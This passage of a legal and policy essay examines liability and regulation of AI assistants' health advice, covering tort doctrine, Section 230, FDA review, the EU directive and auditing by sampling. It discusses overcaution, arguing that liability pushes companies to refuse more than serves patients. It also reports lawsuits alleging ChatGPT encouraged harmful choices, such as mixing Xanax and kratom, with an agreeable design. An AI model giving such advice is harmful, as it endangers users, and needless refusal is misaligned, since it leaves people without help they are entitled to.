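| Strict product liability | A defect in a product's design or warnings caused the injury, even if the company was careful | Showing that the advice comes from a defective "product" |
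| Negligent misrepresentation | The company carelessly gave false information, and the user reasonably relied on it and was hurt | Showing that it was reasonable to rely on a machine that comes with a disclaimer |

A company's duty to a user is easier to establish than its duty to a stranger. OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about a man who used ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, because it could not have known his plans (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It would struggle to argue that it did not expect health questions, because it publishes how many users ask them.

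The user must then show that the company was careless. One terrible answer doesn't prove that, because a company may have tested its model well and still missed a rare failure. Winters tries to get around this by arguing that ChatGPT broke California's licensing laws, which would create a presumption of carelessness. One of the two laws he cites took effect in January 2026, about six months after his injury, so that part of the argument looks weak.

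Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the product must still have a defect. California courts can find one by weighing a design's risks against its benefits. Once the user shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI could point to millions of useful answers. Tech Justice Law argues that a safer design was available, because OpenAI's systems could already end conversations about copyrighted material. This shows that OpenAI could build an automatic stop, but recognizing a request for song lyrics is much easier than recognizing a blood clot from a remark about a sore groin.

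A company's best defense to a misrepresentation claim is its disclaimer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI warned users that it could be wrong. Defamation has different rules, but a medical user would face a similar argument. OpenAI also warned Winters that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and told him to check important information. According to eMarketer, his church also thought he should go to the hospital. He brings no separate misrepresentation claim but alleges deception under California's unfair competition law. In California, his own carelessness would normally reduce his damages for negligence but not end the case.

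Causation seems likely to be the hardest element to prove in most cases about medical advice, because the user was often ill already. Suppose 75% of patients with some condition survive if they get treatment promptly and 60% survive if they wait. If an assistant wrongly tells 100 of them to wait, 40 will die, and prompt treatment would have saved 15 of those. For any one of the 40, the chance that the advice made the difference is 15 in 40, or about 38%. A plaintiff normally has to show that the advice more likely than not made the difference, so all 40 families could lose, even though the advice killed 15 people. Some states allow damages for a lost chance of survival in malpractice cases, but California courts have generally refused.

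The user must also have followed the advice. Winters has an advantage if he can show that he stayed in the recliner because of ChatGPT, since the immobility may have caused the clots as well as delaying their treatment. The level of lamotrigine in Wan's blood was 0.64 micrograms per milliliter, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14, which supports the claim that she had largely stopped taking it. But sudden death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medicine, and OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway.

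A record of the conversation often survives, so the court can read exactly what the assistant told the user and when. This gives plaintiffs one advantage over people injured by a supplement, who may have thrown away the bottle.

### The mushroom book and the flight chart

Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California ruled against them. The court held that product liability law covered the book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. They also held that a publisher has no general duty to check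 whether its books are accurate.

The same court had treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a plane crash near Las Vegas. The numbers on the chart were correct, but it showed the approach to the airport from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, one covering 15 miles and the other three. The chart was defective because a pilot could easily assume the scales matched. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart's maker was liable even though the error came from a government landing procedure, because the company had turned the government's text into its own product.

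The court in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

People can use an assistant much like a book, as when they ask it to explain the debate over antidepressants, or more like a chart, as when they enter a child's weight and expect a dose of painkiller they can act on at once. The exchanges that Winters describes seem closer to the chart, because ChatGPT allegedly turned his symptoms into instructions about when to worry. The *Brocklesby* decision also makes it harder for a company to excuse an error by blaming the websites its model learned from.

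*Winter* would protect OpenAI from negligence claims less than it protected Putnam. Putnam had only distributed somebody else's book, and the court did not decide whether the authors were liable. Generated advice has no outside author to sue, and the company that trained the model had far more control over its answers than Putnam had over the book. But the concern that liability would discourage ideas still applies, especially where doctors disagree. The First Amendment defense discussed earlier is a separate question.

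### What the chatbot rulings have settled

The most important ruling so far came in the Character.AI suicide case mentioned earlier. In May 2025, the federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In the same decision, she held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. The ruling, which binds no other court, effectively applies the distinction between the chart and the mushroom book within a single app.

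If other judges follow it, a user would do better to complain about how the assistant works than about a wrong answer. Winters' lawyers take this approach in their complaint, which lists as defects ChatGPT's humanlike manner, its tendency to agree, its memory of past conversations, and the way it encourages long exchanges. They still need to connect these features to the injury, and that connection depends on what ChatGPT told him about his symptoms. A court may therefore find it hard to separate the design from the words.

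California courts may be less receptive to product liability claims. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge in charge of the state's social media cases held that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability law to platform features, and reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Plaintiffs can evidently win even if the court does not treat the platform as a product, but they have to prove that the company was careless.

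The suicide cases against OpenAI have resolved much less. In February 2026 a California court issued a procedural order grouping twelve cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT (Murphy (2026), *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, reported by National Law Review). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because the state cases would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He did not decide whether ChatGPT's output is a product.

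### Does Section 230 protect generated answers?

Because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law, people usually cannot sue Facebook over another user's false post about a cancer cure. The law prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as one of its providers, and the law does not protect a company from liability for information it provided itself.

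This protection does not seem to cover a new treatment plan composed by a model, because the company's own system wrote the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they do not think it covers generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

The company could reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. This argument is much more plausible when an assistant searches the web and quotes a clinic's page word for word than when it writes one patient a schedule that no website ever contained.

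No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 applies to a chatbot's medical advice. The makers of Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when they asked the Florida judge to dismiss the suicide case, so her ruling doesn't settle the question. The social media cases offer plaintiffs another way around the law. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that, in Judge Carolyn Kuhl's view, Section 230 does not bar claims about a platform's design, as long as the plaintiffs do not seek to hold the platform liable for letting harmful content exist. When Meta raised Section 230 again, she referred the company to her earlier ruling (Kuhl (2026), in *Minute Order*). Under that reasoning, a user could still sue over a feature such as an assistant's memory, even if a court thought the assistant's words came from other people.

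### What the ephedra suits achieved

Private lawsuits can put pressure on sellers while an agency is still gathering evidence, as they did with the stimulant ephedra. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra in 1997 and banned it in 2004. Meanwhile, users who had suffered strokes and heart attacks sued the makers. Insurance became expensive, and Twinlab, a large supplement company, said in early 2003 that it would stop selling ephedra, partly because of that cost. Metabolife, the best-known seller, gave the FDA more than 14,000 records of customers' health complaints in 2002, while it faced both lawsuits and a criminal investigation.

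The suits compensated people less reliably. Four Metabolife users won $4.1 million from an Alabama jury, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 2005 because their experts had not reliably shown that the product caused their injuries. That year the judge handling the federal ephedra cases in New York was more lenient, letting experts testify that ephedra could have contributed to a stroke as long as they didn't claim that science had established it. Metabolife filed for bankruptcy in 2005 with many claims unresolved.

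Ephedra was also easier to sue over than an assistant. Thousands of people had taken the same ingredient and suffered similar injuries, so lawyers could use one expert's work in many cases. Winters' clots and Wan's seizure disorder have little in common medically, so proving one case does little to prove the other. But both cases involve GPT-4o, and lawyers may be able to reuse evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested it. That evidence may be as valuable as the damages, since no agency requires OpenAI to publish it.

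### The developer, the deployer and the clinician

When someone consults ChatGPT directly, its developer is the obvious company to sue. But often another company deploys the model in its own app, or a doctor uses it to treat a patient.

The deployer chooses the instructions, the advertising and the kind of patient the app serves, so it will usually share responsibility. *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, from the law firm Hooper Lundy, advises companies that put models in patient-facing products to check that their messages and design fit both health law and the developer's policies. A developer may cite those policies to shift the blame, but it might still be liable because product law can also apply to a company that supplies a defective component. The judge in the Character.AI case let a claim of this kind continue against Google, which had allegedly helped to build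 the underlying model. Being able to sue the developer matters to patients because a small app company may be unable to pay.

Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

A doctor who follows a bad suggestion remains responsible for it under malpractice law, which compares the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Medical groups want developers to bear more of the responsibility. They told the FDA in October 2026 that technology companies should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for faults that a doctor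 cannot see, such as a model that does worse for a particular group of patients, but less so for a dose that any doctor should recognize as too high. As the models improve, doctors may also have to explain why they ignored a good suggestion.

### Would FDA approval shield the maker?

Whether an injured patient can sue the maker of a medical device depends on the kind of FDA review the device went through. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law over the catheter's design or label, because it had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices, and the Court counted a jury's verdict as a requirement. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules and state law imposes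 the same duty.

Most AI-enabled devices take an easier route than full approval, called clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance generally does not block suits by injured patients. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval but only 20 on a clearance. Drug approval usually doesn't protect a maker from claims over inadequate warnings either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection won even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

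ChatGPT has no FDA approval to use as a defense against lawsuits. If OpenAI denies that its assistant is a medical device, it avoids the FDA's rules but gives up any chance of this defense. Full approval would be hard to obtain for a model that changes every few months. If a company did obtain it, patients would lose much of their right to sue, which is a good reason not to grant the protection after a light review.

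### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and a company cannot exclude its liability with a contract term.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them, provided the injured person shows that they are likely. That would help someone in Winters' position, who cannot see how the model arrived at its advice.

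But under the directive's preamble, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's highest court had taken the same view in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, whose health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

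An assistant is software that produces information, so a company could argue that the program worked properly and only its answer was wrong. That argument seems weaker than the newspaper's, because producing suitable answers is what the software is for. European courts will have to decide whether to accept it, and American courts must decide whether to treat an assistant like the mushroom book or like the chart.

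### More care or more refusals?

Those who favor liability argue that a company will take more care if it has to pay for the injuries it causes. The ephedra lawsuits support this argument, since they helped push a dangerous product off the market before the ban, and the public lost very little when it went. But fear of lawsuits can also drive out useful products. In the 1980s, suits over the whooping cough vaccine led several makers to stop selling it, and in 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate injured children without proof of fault.

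Some of an AI assistant's answers are more like ephedra, and others are more like the vaccine. Refusing to plan a secret withdrawal from an epilepsy drug would do almost no harm, but refusing to tell someone whether their symptoms are an emergency could kill them. A person whom the assistant injures with bad advice may have a tort claim, while a person it refuses to advise probably has none. That gives the company a reason to refuse more often than is good for patients.

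Early signs do not show a general retreat from medical advice. OpenAI changed its usage policy on medical advice on October 29, 2025, days before seven families and users sued it over other harms. Hooper Lundy describes the change as a restriction on what people may use ChatGPT for, not a change in how it answers. A little over two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The company may want users more than it fears lawsuits. Liability may also mostly produce better disclaimers, which cost less than careful answers or refusals and, judging by research on supplements, do little for users.

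The lawsuit over the death of Sam Nelson, a college student, gives the best case for refusing some questions. His family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom on the day of his overdose (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). The family also alleges that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs and answered them only after GPT-4o arrived (PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*), which would mean that OpenAI had a safer response and gave it up. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company keeps strengthening its safeguards, according to Legal Reader.

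Winters goes much further. He wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusals, and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Such an order might have kept him from sitting in the recliner for weeks, but it might also have stopped ChatGPT from telling him that a sore groin after sitting still for that long can mean a blood clot. Damages seem more likely to make the company careful because they leave it free to find a better answer, provided that courts compare the assistant's design with a realistic alternative and consider the people whom a refusal would harm.

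## How could the rules for health claims be applied to model outputs?

Congress designed most of the tools for regulating health claims with fixed labels and advertisements in mind, but many could still work for AI assistants if regulators applied them to the system that produces the answers instead of to each sentence. Regulators need to know how an assistant tends to answer, and they need to know it sooner than a lawsuit can settle whether one answer was careless, which can take years. For example, a user with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin, the usual first drug for the disease, might ask whether berberine, a plant compound sold as a supplement, can replace it.

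### Three answers about berberine

Berberine seems to lower blood sugar. In 2008 researchers randomly assigned 36 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes to berberine or metformin. In the berberine group, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, fell from 9.5% to 7.5% in three months. A later analysis of 46 trials found an average HbA1c reduction of 0.73 percentage points. *Effects of administering berberine alone or in combination on type 2 diabetes* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 50 trials and found that berberine alone lowered fasting blood sugar, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

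*Natural Bioactive Compounds Targeting Key Hallmarks of Aging* calls the 36-person trial the first direct evidence that a natural compound could match a first-line drug. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies* objects that the trial was too small and short to show that berberine is as good as metformin, and had no results on heart or kidney disease. The objection is right, because such a small trial can easily miss a real difference between the two. *Berberine and type 2 diabetes mellitus* adds that most of the pooled data come from Chinese patients, so the results may not apply as well elsewhere. Potency varies between products. Nebraska Medicine's *Is berberine a safe alternative treatment for diabetes?* warns that berberine can change the levels of other medicines in the blood, and that taking it with diabetes drugs can push blood sugar dangerously low.

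The table sorts three invented answers by the FDA's criteria for supplement labels.

| Answer | Text | If a seller printed it on a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Berberine supports healthy blood sugar levels, and you can buy it without a prescription." | Structure/function claim |
| Yes | "Yes. Berberine works as well as metformin, so you can switch." | Disease claim, because the product supposedly replaces a treatment |
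| Cautious | "Don't stop metformin on your own. Berberine has lowered blood sugar in short trials of people with type 2 diabetes, but they don't show that it can replace metformin. Taking both could push your blood sugar too low. If metformin gives you side effects, ask your doctor about other options." | Disease claim, because it describes an effect on diabetes |

Of the three answers, only the vague one could be printed on the bottle without review. Nothing in it is clearly false, but someone who has just asked about replacing metformin would probably take it as a yes. The cautious answer is the safest and has the best evidence behind it, but printing it on the bottle would legally make the product an unapproved drug.

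The criteria apply equally to the "yes" answer and the cautious one because both are about a disease. This is less of a problem for labels, since a seller can leave diabetes out, but an assistant can't avoid the subject when the user has asked about it.

### Evidence before the answer exists

A seller must have evidence before making a health claim. A company cannot have evidence for every sentence its assistant might write, but it can test how the assistant answers a class of questions before release. The test would cover everything that shapes the answers, including the model, its instructions and any search tool.

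For berberine, the company might write 300 versions of the question. In some, the user would mention kidney disease, in some the user would have already stopped metformin, and in some the user would keep pressing for a yes. Diabetes doctors and pharmacists would then grade the answers. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

The company would have to show that its assistant correctly reports the existing evidence on berberine, including how weak it is, but would not have to run its own trial. This avoids the problem that much sound medical advice is not supported by a randomized trial.

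Researchers have already tested assistants in this way. For *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o about the effects of each of 30 supplements on each of six diseases. Two medical professionals sorted the answers into "effective", "uncertain" and "not effective" and compared them with an evidence guide they had written. The models are old now, but a company could use the same method on a new one.

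OpenAI's HealthBench covers much more. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it, and its 34 consensus criteria cover critical behavior, such as sending people to emergency care. But a good average can hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores fell by a third when the test measured worst-case performance. A regulator should therefore ask for results on each class of question, and for the worst answers as well as the average.

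How much testing a company must do could depend on the harm an error would cause. In its August discussion paper, the FDA raised this possibility for medical devices, as Covington notes. For an assistant, it might look like this:

| Question | Harm if the answer is wrong | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| What does HbA1c measure? | Confusion | Automated grading, with experts checking a sample |
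| Does berberine lower blood sugar? | Wasted money, perhaps a drug interaction | Expert grading against a current review of the trials |
| Can berberine replace metformin? | Poorly treated diabetes | Expert grading of hundreds of varied conversations |
| I stopped my insulin and can't stop vomiting. What should I do? | Death | The same, plus a study of whether people understand the advice and act on it |

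The last row needs a study with people because models have done much better when researchers gave them the facts than when ordinary users did.

### Categories and class-wide rules

One strength of the FDA's categories for labels is that they require more review where the stakes are higher. For assistants, the category should depend on what the user might do after reading the answer, not on whether the answer names a disease.

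Anthropic already requires something like this of people and companies that use its models. Its *Usage Policy* classifies recommending that someone start, stop or adjust a medication as high-risk, along with interpreting someone's symptoms or test results. A qualified person must review such advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told clearly that AI helped produce it. An app built on Claude could therefore explain what metformin does without this review, but would need the review before telling a customer to replace the drug.

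The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, also wants an AI product's regulatory status to depend on its function, so that companies cannot avoid regulation by denying a medical purpose. It urged Congress to take this approach in April 2026 (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*). Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik similarly propose standards under the EU's general product safety law that would require health chatbots to perform well on clinically relevant tests, whatever their makers call the products.

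Sorting questions by risk is harder than sorting labels, because the risk category can change during a conversation. A user may mention metformin early and ask twenty messages later about "natural ways to support blood sugar". If the system classifies only the latest message, it will treat a high-risk question as harmless.

Once officials have a category, they could write one rule for all assistants, as the FDA's monographs do for all antacids. A rule about replacing a diabetes drug with a supplement could require every answer to:

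- advise the user not to stop the drug without talking to the prescriber
- describe the supplement's evidence accurately
- mention the danger of low blood sugar
- ask about kidney disease and other medicines if the user hasn't mentioned them

The company would choose the wording. The requirement to ask questions has no equivalent on a label, and it is necessary because the right answer depends on the user.

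*Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* describes an assistant built by Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, that answers from 26 of the center's own monographs on herbs and supplements. The researchers compared it with nine general models on five common questions about subjects such as side effects and drug interactions. The main limitation of this method is that experts have to write and update a monograph for every subject. Berberine, for example, is not among the 26.

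The FDA spent 48 years on its monographs for over-the-counter drugs, which is far too long for this purpose. Medical societies could probably draft rules faster, with an expiry date on each so that old advice does not stay in force. Officials should keep to matters on which doctors largely agree, such as doses and drug interactions. Requiring assistants to take one side on a disputed treatment would invite the kind of First Amendment challenge that Colorado lost in *Chiles*.

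### Warnings that fit the user

Adding "I am not a doctor" to the vague answer would leave it just as misleading. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik cite a randomized trial whose title reports that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The cautious answer's warning about low blood sugar is more useful because it tells this user about a particular danger.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, handled this fairly well. On medical questions, the assistant should give information but not "definitive advice" that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. It should add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, lists what can bring it on,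 suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. In another example, about buying a stock, an answer that offers little beyond a disclaimer also breaks it.

The most important sentence in the cautious answer to the berberine question is the instruction not to stop metformin on one's own. A model that applied the rule against definitive advice too strictly might soften that instruction. A better rule would let the assistant be firm about the safe course but tentative about the diagnosis.

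### What 3,000 good answers prove

A random sample of an AI product's answers can put an upper limit on how common dangerous ones are, even if the number of possible answers is infinite. The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) argues that because of this possibility, nobody can truly assure an AI product's safety.

Suppose an auditor picks *n* answers at random from everything an assistant wrote, and experts find none of them dangerous. If the true share of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor then looks for the highest *p* that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

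(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new operations had no complications.

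If none of 3,000 sampled answers is dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For an assistant that gives 10 million health answers a day, the sample is compatible with as many as 10,000 dangerous ones every day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, because 3/*n* is only an upper limit. The 10 million is an assumption, but probably not too high for the largest assistant. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Even at one question each, that would be about 43 million questions a day.

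To lower the limit to one in a million, an auditor would need 3 million clean answers. At five minutes per answer, experts would spend 250,000 hours grading them, a year's work for about 125 people. A model could grade the answers much more cheaply but would miss some of the bad ones. If it caught 80% of them, the limit for 3,000 clean answers would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%. That is a small increase, but it assumes the misses are random. If the grading model tends to make the same errors as the assistant, it may miss one kind of error every time, and a bigger sample won't fix that.

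Published tests by outsiders are much smaller. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, asking each chatbot each question once, and five trained raters graded the 290 answers. Even if one chatbot had answered all 58 safely, the test could not have ruled out a rate of unsafe answers as high as about 5%.

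### Looking for rare harms

A random sample is also a poor way to find a danger that few users face. Suppose one health question in 10,000 is about replacing a diabetes drug with a supplement. A random sample of 3,000 answers would have a 74% chance of containing no such question, although about 1,000 people would ask one every day. If the auditor tested 300 versions of this question and found no dangerous answer, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers to such questions would be about 1%, or ten people a day. The auditor would learn much more about this danger from a tenth as many answers, provided that the test questions resemble what people really ask.

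Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a limited test. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could forecast the results of asking up to 1,000 times as many. They studied behavior such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and the method may not work as well for medical advice. Even if it does, a test of 3,000 questions could forecast results for only 3 million, less than a third of a day's use in the example.

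Drug regulators have the same problem. *Rule of three* (2008) explains that companies make trials just large enough to show that a drug works, and trials of that size are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. Therefore, only monitoring after the drug goes on sale can find them.

AI assistants have no comparable public system. Doctors sometimes publish individual cases. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik cite a 2025 case of bromism (bromide poisoning) in which AI use played a part. Anthropic asks users to report harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. OpenAI runs monitors that flag possible factual errors in live health answers, according to Search Engine Journal. But companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish from such reports.

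Congress could require developers to send the FDA reports of serious harm, including the conversation, the model version and what happened to the user. Metabolife handed over its complaint records about ephedra only under legal pressure, which suggests that reporting should not be voluntary.

Reports would not show how common a harm is. Someone who replaced metformin with berberine and developed kidney disease years later might never connect the two. But one report could give auditors an idea for a targeted test to run on every leading assistant.

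### Outside audits

Outsiders can check models against the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, focusing on how well each model followed its own company's rules when the same model also judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule about regulated advice. These models are long out of date, and a model can misjudge its own answers, but anyone can repeat such an audit cheaply on new models.

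An audit can show whether a company follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. Outsiders also can't see real users' conversations. When the February test of ChatGPT Health found that it missed emergencies, OpenAI replied that the research might not fully represent real use (RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature*). The reply may be correct, but only OpenAI has the data to show it, which is a good reason to give auditors some access.

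*Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) proposes independent audits, continuous monitoring and a voluntary certificate of safety and effectiveness for mental health tools that people use without a prescription. A voluntary certificate would help careful companies stand out, but the companies with the worst results would presumably not apply. Requiring audits would probably take an act of Congress, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for "lighter touch" regulation of AI.

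Auditors should look especially closely at assistants that help sell something. Dergaa and colleagues want platform audits to find out what goal an assistant serves when it gives diet advice inside an ordering app. An auditor could ask an assistant the same question about berberine with and without a commission on the sale, and check whether the advice changes.

### Penalties and gatekeepers

The FTC's penalties are poorly suited to generated answers. At the 2023 maximum of $50,120 per violation, 10,000 bad answers in one day could cost a company about $500 million. That would punish a company for having many users, even if its assistant made fewer mistakes per answer than any other.

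It makes more sense to penalize a company for what it controls. A regulator that found an assistant recommending berberine as a replacement for metformin could first give its maker a deadline to fix the problem. If the assistant still gave the same advice when asked new versions of the question, the regulator could order the company to restrict such answers, and then impose penalties that grew with time and the number of people affected. The heaviest penalties should be for hiding test results. If a company faced them for every failure it found, it might stop testing.

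Correcting mistakes should also be easier than it was with Listerine. A company can change its assistant for all users at once. If it still has the conversations, it can write to the people who received the bad advice, whereas supplement makers often don't know who bought their product.

Publishers once helped stop crude weight-loss claims by refusing the advertisements. Model developers can play a similar role for the apps that other companies build on their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also bar customers from suggesting that the AI has professional credentials. OpenAI can cut off customers who break the rules, and Anthropic can warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or terminate their accounts.

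A supplement maker whose chatbot told diabetics to switch to berberine would probably violate both companies' rules, and could lose access to its model much faster than the FTC could win a case. But the developers have published little about how often they enforce these rules against health apps, such as the "doctor" chatbots that researchers found in OpenAI's store in 2024.

OpenAI's current rule covers tools that its customers offer to others, not what ChatGPT tells users about a drug such as metformin. The previous version, from October 2025, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*). But OpenAI's head of medical AI said then that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed (The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*). A developer can usefully enforce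 rules on other companies' apps, but someone else has to check the developer's own assistant.

### Refusals, incumbents, privacy and open models

Tests should count unhelpful refusals as failures, because an assistant that refused every medical question would pass any test that counted only dangerous statements. Palmer and Schwan argue that rules must keep these tools easy to access, because many people have no good alternative. They cite an estimate that about half of US counties had no mental health provider, and they point out that people will experiment with the tools whatever regulators do. If the assistant says only "ask your doctor", a user who can't get an appointment may rely on the claims on the berberine bottle.

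For the same reason, lawmakers should not extend Anthropic's requirement of human review to every consumer's question. If one in ten of 10 million daily answers needed a two-minute review, the work would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours every day. Most companies would probably refuse to answer the questions instead.

Requiring heavy testing could also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI can pay hundreds of doctors to write a test, but a small company may not be able to, and rules modeled on OpenAI's test might favor OpenAI's models. Publicly funded tests would reduce both problems, especially if independent experts wrote them and kept some questions secret so developers couldn't train models on them. A small company could also do less testing if its product covered only a few subjects. But it should meet the same safety standard, because bad advice about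 metformin is as dangerous to a user whether the company has 500 users or 300 million.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing. The most accurate sample would be real conversations, but people tell assistants things they might not tell their families. Removing names may not be enough. Palmer and Schwan warn that others can combine supposedly anonymous health data with other sources to build a detailed portrait of a patient. As a reasonable compromise, the company could report only how often each class of question comes up, and auditors could write their own questions in the same proportions. Auditors could read real conversations only if users agreed or had reported an injury. This would miss some problems that occur only in long, personal conversations, like those Winters describes in his lawsuit.

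Open-weight models are the hardest case for this approach. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own hardware, so its developer can't monitor the answers, collect incident reports or correct mistakes in copies people already have. These models can be good enough for people to rely on. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 on HealthBench, close to the 59.8 scored by its closed model o3.

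A regulator could still require tests before release and hold a company responsible if it put the model in a health app. It could do little about someone who runs the model at home, and perhaps should not try, since that person is in much the same position as the reader of a medical book. For now, most people who use AI for health information use a few large services. In EMARKETER's January 2026 survey, 84% of them used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini. Rules for those services would reach most users, unless they made the answers so unhelpful that people switched to a model that nobody supervises.
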